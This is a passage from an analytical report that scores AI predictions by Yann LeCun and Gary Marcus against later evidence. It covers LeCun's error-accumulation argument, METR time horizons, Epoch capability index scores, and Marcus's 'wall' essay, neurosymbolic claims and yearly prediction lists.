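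During the interview, Fridman raised a deeper objection, that text is already compressed because people write down what they noticed and leave out the rest. By LeCun's figure, a minute of looking at a wall delivers about a gigabyte, but nearly all of it repeats the first second. Counting bytes is therefore not enough to determine which facts a learner can recover. The behaviour of an object on a pushed table was a poor example for an argument about bandwidth, because it takes one short sentence to state. The argument is stronger for skills that people rarely put into words, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

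LeCun also chose softer words in 2024. Asked whether a system could build a complete model of the world by prediction, he said "probably yes". For a system that predicts words, his answer was "most probably no", "because language is very poor". He uses "world model" to mean a system that predicts the next state of things from the present state and a possible action. Such a system could try out actions in advance, as a driver near a cliff knows what turning the wheel would do without trying it. He believes prediction is the right way to learn, but objects to the material that language models learn from. In 2022 he had called learning by filling in missing parts "our best shot" at intelligence, and allowed that intelligence might be "just statistics" of a particular kind.

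Tests with video gave some support to his view that seeing is the hard part. In June 2025 Meta's AI laboratory, where LeCun was still chief scientist, released IntPhys 2, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes. Some show possible events and others show impossible ones, such as an object vanishing while out of sight or passing through something solid. A model has to tell which is which, so guessing would score 50%. Most of the models tested scored at about that level, while people were nearly perfect. The method comes from research on infants, who look longer at events that should not happen. The benchmark tested how well the models of mid-2025 understood video, so it doesn't show whether text can teach a model that cups move with tables.

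Some of LeCun's comparisons are too loose to test. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes a post of February 5, 2023, in which LeCun said house cats have "way more common sense" and a better understanding of the world than any language model. Any test would favour one or the other, because a cat cannot sit an exam and a language model cannot jump onto a shelf. The claim therefore cannot be scored, although many people would agree with it. Language Log commented that "smart" can mean many things. It also objected to comparing brains and models by size, because a synapse (a connection between two nerve cells) is much more complicated than a single adjustable number in a network.

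LeCun's claim that text alone cannot produce an intelligent machine is **not yet due**, and it may never get a proper test. The leading developers now use images, sound, reinforcement learning and tools as well as text to build their best models, so if one of those models became intelligent, it would not refute the claim. Failure would not prove the claim either, since it might have some other cause.

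### Do errors add up?

LeCun's other well-known argument is about the way a language model writes, one token after another. In the 2024 interview he said that each token carries some chance of taking the answer out of "the set of reasonable answers". If that chance is e for every token, and the errors are independent of one another, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still good is

P(still good) = (1 − e)^n

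The probability shrinks exponentially with length, and quickly.

| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A thousand tokens is a few pages of text. A model that makes an unrecoverable error once per thousand tokens on average would almost never complete a 10,000-token task correctly. Cutting its error rate to a tenth lets it write ten times as much with the same chance of success, as the diagonal of the table shows.

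The algebra is correct, so any dispute has to be about the assumptions. LeCun called one of them, the independence of errors, "a very strong assumption". He did not discuss the other two, that e is constant and that the model can never undo an error.

Errors are concentrated in some questions and some tokens. Suppose a model has no chance of error on half of all questions and a 0.002 chance of error per token on the other half. The average is still 0.001, but at 10,000 tokens the model gets about half of its answers right, while the formula gives one in 20,000 for the average. Within a single answer, most tokens also have almost no chance of error. Once a programmer or a model has decided how a piece of code will work, much of the remaining code is almost forced. Mistakes tend to occur at a few decisions, and the number of decisions grows more slowly than the number of tokens.

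Recovery makes an even larger difference. Let c be the chance per token that an answer which has gone wrong gets back on track. Then the probability of being on track after n tokens is

P(n) = c/(c + e) + [e/(c + e)] × (1 − c − e)^n

If c is zero, this reduces to LeCun's formula. If c is greater than zero, the second term shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer, and the probability settles at c/(c + e). With e at 0.001 and c at 0.01, the probability is about 91% whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or a million. LeCun's probability falls to zero because he assumes that no answer ever recovers.

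Reasoning models recover from their mistakes often enough to make a difference. Their training rewards a correct final answer regardless of errors along the way, and they learn to go back over their steps and try again. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on hard problems rose as the model spent more computation on each one, whereas under LeCun's formula extra length can only reduce the chance of success. An agent that runs its own code can also use error messages to correct itself. LeCun's argument was about a model writing alone, and it does not cover a system that gets information from the world while it works. Further reasoning still can't undo some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

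### What METR's measurements add

The best long-run evidence on the length of tasks AI systems can complete comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what these systems can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agents' success to the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds on half its attempts.

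A model's 50% horizon can be put in LeCun's terms by assuming that the model has a constant chance of failing during each minute's worth of human work. The horizon then determines that chance. The horizons below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Implied chance of failure per minute of human work |
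|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 0.2% |

The horizon grew about ninetyfold in under three years, and METR put its doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. All four systems write one token at a time. Something in their training, tools or ability to correct themselves greatly reduced the rate of failure.

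LeCun may still be right that, for any one model, the probability of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that a constant chance of failing during each minute of work described METR's first results well. But LeCun gave Fridman no lower limit for e in his formula, and his argument includes no reason why the rate of failure should stop falling from one model to the next.

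METR attaches several caveats to its figures. The time horizon measures how long people need for a task, not how long a model can work unattended. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can usually check the results, so they are the kind of work where reinforcement learning helps most. A 50% success rate is also low for anything that matters. METR (March 2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, described a correction that cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the lower rows of the table are probably somewhat too high. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of these corrections comes close to cancelling a ninetyfold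 rise.

LeCun's error-accumulation argument is partly right. If it means that writing token by token makes long answers almost certain to go wrong, it is false, because current models produce long chains of reasoning and long programs that turn out correct. METR's figures are consistent with a weaker reading, that a given model fails more often as the work gets longer. LeCun's own qualification about independence supports the weaker reading, but he made the argument in reply to a question about whether false statements by language models are a fundamental flaw, which encourages the stronger one.

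### Whether language models are a dead end

LeCun's larger claim is that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that something else will replace them. In 2024 he named four abilities that an intelligent system needs: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He said language models either lack all four or have them only "in a very primitive way". That qualification makes the claim hard to disprove with almost any counterexample, because a critic who produces a model that reasons must still show that its reasoning is not primitive. A moment later he said more firmly that such models "certainly can't plan", a claim that others have tested thoroughly on planning problems.

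In January 2025, on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos, LeCun said the current kind of language model had a shelf life of probably three to five years. He said that within five years nobody in their right mind would still be using such models, at least not "as the central component of an AI system". Because of that qualification, software that uses a language model in a minor role in 2030 would not prove him wrong.

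His position has not softened since. Brown University (2026) reported a talk in which he said an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested is counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence. "It's complete BS," he said. He gave no deadline in the talk. Alliancy (September 2026), in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, quoted him as calling them "not a viable path" to that goal. In the Brown talk he was also making a claim about investors' motives, which may be false even if he is right about the technology, because companies can earn a good deal from systems that write code or answer customers without reaching human level.

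LeCun told Manyika that there is "no question" in his mind that machines will eventually match people in every domain. In 2024 he said this was at least a decade away and probably much more, and later that year he spoke of several years, if not a decade. It is too early to check either estimate, and they overlap only at about ten years.

The greatest obstacle to scoring the dead-end claim is the term "language model", because LeCun does not count systems that search among candidate answers as pure language models. If such a system did most human work in 2029, he could say that a language model had not done it, and his critics could say that one had. The term therefore has to be defined now, before anyone knows the outcome. A workable rule is that a system counts as a language model if its main component learned chiefly by predicting tokens and still produces its output token by token, whatever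 search, tools or extra training the developers have added. A system whose main component predicts abstract states of the world, as in LeCun's own research programme, would not count. The rule is fair to LeCun because he himself distinguishes predicting every detail of the input from predicting in a more abstract space.

| Claim | Date and deadline | What would prove it wrong | Verdict in October 2026 |
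|---|---|---|---|
| Language models have the four abilities not at all, or only primitively. | March 2024, no deadline | Nothing, until someone defines "primitive" | Cannot be scored |
| Nobody sensible will use them as the central component of an AI system. | January 2025, due by January 2030 | Most of the widely used AI systems still have one at their centre in January 2030. | Not yet due |
| Language models will not reach human-level intelligence. | Repeated up to September 2026, no deadline | A system that meets the rule above does most mental work as well as people. | Not yet due |

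LeCun's forecast that language models will become obsolete is the most useful of these for judging him, because it has a deadline and contradicts the persistence forecast, which says that language models will remain central. If he is right, he will have beaten that baseline. As of October 2026, the leading companies still build their main products around language models, and the deadline is a little over three years away.

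LeCun has softened his position somewhat on code and mathematics. In the conversation with Manyika, he complained mainly about the cost of fine-tuning, since experts have to supply good answers and developers can never cover the infinite universe of questions. But "if the outputs are programs or mathematical proofs, you can run and check them," he said, and the developers can have the system rate itself. More often, he thought, a person still has to judge.

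That exception covers the fields where language models have improved most since 2024. When a computer can check the answers, developers can generate unlimited new problems and train on the results, so the cost of human experts no longer limits training. LeCun presented automatic checking as a detail of how training works and did not draw this conclusion. He has not withdrawn his claim that the models lack an understanding of the world. His case now rests mainly on areas where checking is slow or expensive, such as handling objects, dealing with people, and acting in situations nobody has described.

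## Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall

Gary Marcus's best-known prediction is about a trend, so no single answer from a model can refute it, whereas one good answer was enough to count against LeCun's claim that a language model would never learn a particular fact. On March 10, 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine *Nautilus*. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, is used to build every language model. Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and LeCun had publicly ridiculed him.

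### What Marcus wrote and what he left out

Most of the essay is about whether deep learning can be trusted. Marcus described it as a technique for recognising patterns, good enough to find a rabbit among the photos on his phone but not for driving or medicine, where one error can kill. He thought it did worst on "outliers", cases unlike those in the training data. His main example from language was GPT-3, which he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given a story about a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die.

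In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found regular patterns, known as "scaling laws", in how language models get better at predicting text as developers make them larger and give them more data. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever. He thought the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited DeepMind's work on models larger than GPT-3, where extra size helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper in which bigger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

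Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, which stores information as codes that stand for things and processes those codes by explicit rules, as ordinary software does. He pointed to a 2021 contest to build programs that play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time. A program made only of explicit rules outscored the best deep learning entries three to one. He favored hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems because much human knowledge already exists in symbols, neural networks struggled even with arithmetic, symbols suit complex reasoning and formal checking, and people can inspect symbols.

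Marcus gave no date, threshold or test for his claim, and the word "wall" appears only in the title. He wrote that growing interest in hybrids had made him somewhat optimistic about AI for the first time in 40 years, and he did not predict that it would stop improving. He had already written in a 2018 paper that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and said there that he had anticipated this in 2012. A claim that a trend is about to end especially needs a date, because anyone who repeats it every few years has a good chance of being right eventually.

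### Three readings of the essay

The title and the text support different claims, so each needs its own resolution rule.

| Reading | Right if | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| The measured ability of deep learning systems stops rising. | The record on a broad index stands still for 18 months. | The record keeps rising, and scores on hard new tests rise too. |
| Bigger pre-training, by itself, brings diminishing returns. | A tenfold increase buys clearly less than earlier ones did, and developers look elsewhere for most of their gains. | Each tenfold increase buys about as much as the last. |
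| Lasting progress needs neurosymbolic methods. | Systems improve in reasoning only where symbolic parts do some of the work. | Neural networks make large gains in reasoning without symbolic parts. |

In a 2026 post on X, Marcus rejected the reading that his essay was about the upper limits of AI. He summarised it as an argument that pure scaling of language models would not reach AGI and that developers would need symbolic tools. This narrower meaning counts because he expressed it at the time. It appears in the essay itself, and in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* he quotes a May 2022 passage in which he allowed that scaling might be better than any other available method but said that it still didn't really work.

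Even so, the claim should also be scored as one about ability, because that is what "hitting a wall" ordinarily means. Marcus has claimed credit for coining the phrase, so he can't blame an editor for the title.

### Did measured ability stop rising?

A single benchmark is a poor way to track progress over time, because scores flatten as they approach 100% even if the models are still improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tries to avoid this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale, so that harder tests can still measure progress once models score near the top on easier ones. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

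| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 or 167 |

The two figures for Astra come from different Epoch pages. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives 166. Epoch also changed its statistical method in 2026, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. A one-point difference matters little beside a rise of about 41 points. In late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

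The record rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1 and by about 24 in the next 21 months. Epoch AI estimates that the best score began growing about 90% faster in April 2024. Whether this counts as acceleration depends on whether a point represents the same improvement at 130 as at 160, which is hard to establish, but the record rose either way.

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 remained the top model for roughly a year, longer than any model since. That was the only period that looked like a wall, and someone judging the essay in early 2024 might have wrongly concluded that Marcus was right. Counting a stall as a wall only if it lasts 18 months, or any other period longer than a year, avoids that mistake.

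Scores on hard benchmarks also rose quickly. FrontierMath is Epoch's set of unpublished mathematics problems, and its hardest tier contains research-level questions. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports a best score of about 5% when Epoch launched that tier in July 2025 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The two scores come from different sets of problems. The tier had 50 problems at launch, and the corrected version has 43, after Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty answer keys could have lowered the 2025 score. But if the same share of the top tier was faulty, a model that solved everything would still have scored about 58%, so the errors can't explain a score of 5%.

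ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on games they have never seen. When it appeared in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. By November it was 81.2%, according to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), a column that weighs Marcus's case. The test setup did not change, since both scores come from the same minimal harness. A harness is the program that passes a game's state to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

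Marcus's claim can be partly defended because the gains are uneven. In early 2025 he wrote in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that reasoning models had improved in certain fields, such as coding and mathematics, but not across the board as GPT-4 had. An index can't fully answer this, because benchmarks favour questions whose answers can be graded. Games are better evidence, and Marcus himself used one, NetHack, as an example in 2022. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy game that also changes every time, to winning over 90% of runs. Those wins were only at base difficulty, and in a different game from the one Marcus chose. But he thought the symbolic program had won at NetHack because nobody can memorise a dungeon that is new each time, and the same obstacle has not stopped these models in Slay the Spire.

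The claim that the measured ability of deep learning systems would stop rising was **wrong**.

### Diminishing returns from pre-training

In one sense nobody disputed the claim about scaling. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves fitted a curve in which the training loss falls with computing power C roughly as

loss = a × C^(−0.05)

where a is a constant. Multiplying C by ten reduces the loss by about 11%, and multiplying it by a hundred reduces it by about 21%. Each further 11% costs ten times as much as the one before. OpenAI had therefore published diminishing returns two years before Marcus warned of them. His claim adds something only if the gains in useful ability fell off as well, or if the curve itself bent.

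Neither had happened to a significant degree by March 2022. GPT-4 arrived a year later, and in *Five ways* Marcus calls it "one more huge advance", though he adds that he had been agnostic about how many leaps were left. His suggestion that the limit might already be near was premature.

The evidence began to favour Marcus in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had championed scaling and had since started a rival company, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The following month he said at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that pre-training as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. Marcus also lists Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, among those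 who came to say that scaling laws are not laws of physics. Altman disagreed, writing on X that "there is no wall".

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access, said it had used about ten times as much pre-training computation as GPT-4. He found everything a little better, in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI's own figures show why many people were disappointed. On a hard mathematics competition for school students, GPT-4.5 scored 37%, against 9% for the older GPT-4o, but o3-mini, a small and much cheaper reasoning model, scored 87%. On science questions written for experts, GPT-4.5 scored 71%, GPT-4o 54% and o3-mini 80%. OpenAI charged 30 times as much for GPT-4.5's input as for GPT-4o's and withdrew the model from its developer service that July.

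The same figures also count against a strong version of the claim. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on both tests, and it did much better on short factual questions, although Marcus had named truthfulness as a quality that scaling did little to improve. A tenfold increase in pre-training still improved the model, but reinforcement learning had become a more efficient way to improve models.

Other evidence is harder to interpret than either side suggests. In a 2025 opinion article for The New York Times' *How to Rethink A.I.*, Marcus pointed out that Elon Musk's Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 and was only moderately better. According to the company, much of that increase went into reinforcement learning, so the comparison is weak evidence about pre-training alone. By contrast, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, credited the success of Gemini 3 partly to a drastic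 jump from better pre-training and saw "no walls in sight". He was promoting his own product, and pre-training can improve without getting bigger. Developers rarely publish results for a model before its further training, so outsiders can't separate the effects of pre-training from those of later training.

Epoch AI notes that the faster progress after April 2024 roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The match is loose, since OpenAI didn't release a first version of o1 until that September. But Epoch AI's observation is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training.

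Defenders of scaling now often use the word more broadly than Marcus did. Infobae quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic recalling in February 2026 his old hypothesis that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, data and length of training. By that definition, spending ten times more on reinforcement learning is also scaling, and scaling is still producing gains.

Marcus's claim about pre-training is **partly right**. It was too early if taken literally to mean that the limit was near in March 2022. But he was right if he meant that pre-training alone would not keep delivering most of the gains, which many people in the field doubted at the time. His "perhaps" is too vague for a useful Brier score.

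### What counts as neurosymbolic

Sutskever agreed with Marcus that pre-training was slowing, but not necessarily about what to do next. Marcus had recommended symbol manipulation, but the developers chose reinforcement learning.

Marcus answers that the developers adopted symbols as well and won't admit it. He has counted AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as neurosymbolic since 2022. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026) he added Code Interpreter, the tool that lets ChatGPT write and run programs, arguing that a model that calls code hands part of the work to symbolic AI. His main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that on March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the program's source code in a routine update. Marcus found a 3,167-line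 component at its centre, built largely from if-then rules with 486 branch points. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

Infobae cites an estimate from a study by two universities, in Abu Dhabi and London, that 98.4% of the leaked code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. The percentage is less impressive than it looks because it counts lines of code, which don't include the model's billions of learned numbers.

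Critics reply that this is ordinary software engineering with a grander name. In Claude Code, a neural network still chooses what to do, while the surrounding program manages permissions, tools and memory and contains no knowledge specific to the task. If running code is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, almost any product that contains a neural network qualifies, and no evidence could disprove the claim that progress needs neurosymbolic methods.

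Marcus was already using his broad definition in 2022, when he wrote that virtually all software manipulates symbols and counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a hybrid because it searched through possible moves. But the definition is vague. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), Marcus says that neurosymbolic AI includes "a very large universe" of methods. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, says in the same article that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

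Sutton objects to knowledge that people write by hand, while Marcus defends computation by explicit rules, whoever writes them. When a language model writes a short Python program and runs it, the program is symbolic in Marcus's sense, but no person wrote it, so both men can see the same system as support for their views.

Testing the value of the symbolic part means adding or removing it and measuring the difference. Results from the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2024 and 2025 come close to such a test. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language that let a program check every step. Within days Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, predicted that generative AI, the approach behind ChatGPT, "will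 soon flame out". A year later a version of Google's Gemini and an unreleased OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language with no formal checker, so in this field neural networks alone had overtaken the hybrids within a year.

Marcus's answer to this example is that programs can help train a model even if it later works without them. He points out in *Five ways* that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, learned partly from a rule-based system that checked its answers. Such a checker is a symbolic program, but in 2022 he had argued for putting symbols inside the system to hold its knowledge and carry out its reasoning, and a checker that marks answers during training does neither.

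ARC-AGI-3 results roughly show how much the model and the harness each contribute. Since September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation has tested models on its minimal harness and on one adapted to use the memory features each company designed for its own model. In November, according to Infobae, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79.3% on the minimal harness and 97.7% on the adapted one, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% and 99.1%. A better harness can remove most of the remaining shortfall. The much larger rise in the best score on the minimal harness since March came from the models, since that harness did not change.

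Symbolic parts seem to help most with reliability. OpenAI reported in August 2024 that training alone got a model to follow a fixed output format 93% of the time in its test. The model reached 100% only after engineers added a rule that prevents any other output. A company that wants to cap refunds at $500 is safer putting the limit in the payment program than in the model's instructions. But Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that with each new model his team deletes instructions and code it no longer needs. He said nearly everything left, apart from the visual interface, is for security, permissions and automatic checks.

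The experiments that favour hybrids most clearly are small. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marcus describes a test at Tufts University on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time. A neural network combined with a symbolic planner succeeded on 95% of attempts with three blocks, against 34% for the best purely neural model for controlling robots. With four blocks, which none of the systems had practised, the hybrid succeeded on 78% of attempts and the neural models failed. The hybrid also used far less energy. The researcher Jiayuan Mao told *Scientific American* that a neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about objects in a scene, while her hybrid reached 92% with 1% as many. Both tasks have a structure that people already know how to write down. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, has a simple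 exact solution, which gives a planner an obvious advantage.

To establish his claim, Marcus would have to show that the advantage of hybrid systems extends to broad, open-ended work and does not shrink with each new model. His critics would have to show that a neural network can become dependable without hard rules around it. They would also have to say in advance which tools they don't count as symbolic, because otherwise they, like Marcus, could reinterpret any result in their favor.

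The claim that lasting progress needs neurosymbolic methods is **partly right**, depending on what counts as neurosymbolic. It is wrong about the progress so far if the symbolic parts must take part in the reasoning, because models made large gains without them. Counting code execution and automatic checks makes it right about the best products of 2026, but such a broad definition also made the claim easy to fulfill. Marcus's claim that trustworthy AI or AGI will need hybrid systems is **not yet due**. Many specialists share his doubts about scaling. In a March 2025 survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited by Infobae, 76% thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence.

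### Why both sides cite the essay

People who mock the essay quote its title, which index scores since 2023 have contradicted. But Marcus cites its paragraphs about scaling and hybrids, which were right, and he can support them by quoting Sutskever and the source code of Claude Code.

Marcus's subject has also become much narrower. In 2022 he wrote about deep learning, of which he thought language models were one example, but his recent summaries are about the *pure scaling of LLMs*. A reasoning model is a deep learning system that developers did not build by pure scaling, so its success counts against the title of his 2022 essay and in favour of his later summary of the essay. His opponents also change his claim when they treat a hedged warning about one method as a prediction that AI would stop improving.

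The essay's complaint about reliability has held up better than either slogan. Marcus's *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* (February 2026) cited a review by Caltech and Stanford researchers that catalogued reasoning failures in current models, including those sold as reasoning systems. Marcus disclosed that one of the researchers had worked at his first company. Writers who think AI is advancing very fast make related complaints. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. Marcus did not expect ability to rise so far while reliability lagged. In *Five ways* he conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system such as Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for compiling reports from the web, might work.

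## Marcus's yearly prediction lists and his own grading

The predictions in Marcus's 2022 essay had no deadline, but he has since published numbered predictions about a particular model or year and graded several of the lists. Most of these predictions expire on a known date, so they are easier to score than the essay's. The problem with his grades is that he also wrote the predictions and decided afterwards what they meant.

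Checking an author's own grade adds one step to the usual procedure. Before looking at the author's tally, the scorer sorts the predictions by subject, separating what models can do from profits, lawsuits and laws, and notes whether each one forecasts change or no change.

### Seven predictions for GPT-4, reused for GPT-5

Marcus made seven "dark predictions" about GPT-4 in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, published on Christmas Day 2022, three months before OpenAI released the model. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, ran the same list. He expected GPT-4 to make baffling, unpredictable errors and to reason unreliably about the physical, psychological and mathematical world. It would hallucinate (state falsehoods fluently), and programmers would be unable to connect its output reliably to other software. It would fall short of AGI, and the problem of aligning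 it with human values would remain unsolved. Finally, he predicted that language models would be only part of the route to AGI, and that within a decade the field would move from pure scaling to combining them with other techniques.

In August 2025, shortly before the release of GPT-5, Marcus published the list again. He said he had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and trimmed a few lines. He wrote that he had been "right on the money" with the original list.

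That is fair for GPT-4. The first six predictions were right, and the seventh is not yet due because part of it is about what historians will write in 2043.

The fourth prediction holds up less well for GPT-5. By August 2025 OpenAI could guarantee that a model's output followed a fixed format, and coding agents routinely passed such output straight to other programs. The content could still be wrong, so the prediction is partly right. Marcus also dropped a line saying that the model would not be reliable enough to give medical advice and another saying that bad actors would eventually copy much of the model. He did not explain why.

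Marcus takes the reuse of his list as evidence that the problems had lasted. It is also evidence that the list was too coarse to show progress, since GPT-5 was much more capable by any broad measure. For example, the prediction "will still be unreliable" is true whether a model fails half the time or one time in fifty.

Both versions also contain an optimistic forecast outside the numbered seven. Marcus guaranteed in 2022 that GPT-4 would blow minds, and it did. He reused the sentence for GPT-5, but by the end of the year he was calling that model "underwhelming", so by his own later judgment the second forecast failed.

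### The 2024 list and the inversion test

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year. The following January, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, graded the same list after Marcus asked him for a critique. He wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two described 2024 better. This is a harder test for vague predictions, which often seem right because nothing flatly contradicts them.

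One of Marcus's seven predictions was that there would be 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4. Habryka counted more than 20, from over 10 companies, based on the computing power used to train each model. In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison used a leaderboard built from users' votes and found that 18 organisations had models ranked above the original GPT-4. Both counts are above Marcus's range, so the prediction was probably wrong. But lhl, a pseudonymous blogger who went through the list, called it broadly right, and the companies he named come to ten if OpenAI is included. Marcus replied to Habryka that there were very few such models when he made the prediction, and that his number had surprised people. He deserves some credit for predicting an increase, and "at least seven" would have been correct, but he also set an upper limit.

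Marcus had also predicted "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" for 2024. Habryka thought there had plainly been a massive advance, because reasoning models appeared that year. The blogger lhl agreed, and pointed out that the best score on a test of repairing real software had risen from 23.2%, for an agent built on GPT-4, to 55%. Marcus answered that GPT-5 was his explicit yardstick and that it had not arrived. The prediction was partly right, because there was a massive advance but no GPT-5.

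The table gives a verdict for each item, along with the two outside gradings. Habryka scored every item between 0 and 1, while the blogger graded only four.

| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka | lhl | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 GPT-4 level models | 0.35 | Right | Partly right |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Wrong | Partly right |
| Price wars | 1 | Half right | Right |
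| Very little moat (lasting advantage) for anyone | 0.8 | Half right | Partly right |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | – | Right |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | – | Cannot be scored |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | – | Partly right |

Habryka's marks add up to 3.25 out of 7. He allowed that someone could defend 4, or at a stretch 5.

His test depends on how he words the opposite of each prediction. For "modest lasting corporate adoption" he wrote that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in US history. He still thought 2024 belonged at the fast extreme, even though his wording counted anything in the wide range between the two as correct for Marcus. Marcus objected that companies had tried the technology without getting the return they expected, and that a trial is not adoption. People discussing the grades could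 not agree on whether "modest" described the adoption or how long it would last. Because the prediction included no number, it has no agreed opposite.

The grade for the item on profits depends on which companies count. Habryka included Nvidia, which sells the chips and made a great deal of money. Marcus said he had meant the companies that build models, which is the more natural reading of a list about models. But he also reported that most of those companies had lost money, and if so, there were hardly any profits to split.

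### Twenty-five predictions for 2025

In his 2025 list, Marcus marked 17 predictions as high confidence, 6 as medium and 2 as low. This was an improvement, although he attached no probabilities to the labels. At the end of the year he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct but did not say which one had failed.

| High-confidence prediction | Subject | Change or continuity | Independent verdict |
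|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI in 2025 | Ability | Continuity | Right |
| No system solves more than four of the Marcus-Brundage tasks | Ability | Continuity | Right |
| Profits from AI models stay modest or nonexistent | Business | Continuity | Right |
| Little US regulation; much of the world looks increasingly to Europe | Regulation | Continuity in the US, change elsewhere | Partly right |
| AI safety institutes advise but have little legal power | Regulation | Continuity | Right |
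| Generative AI remains unreliable | Ability | Continuity | Right |
| Hallucinations continue | Ability | Continuity | Right |
| Reasoning errors continue | Ability | Continuity | Right |
| Agents get endless hype but are far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | Ability | Continuity | Right |
| No humanoid robot comes close to a versatile household helper | Ability | Continuity | Right |
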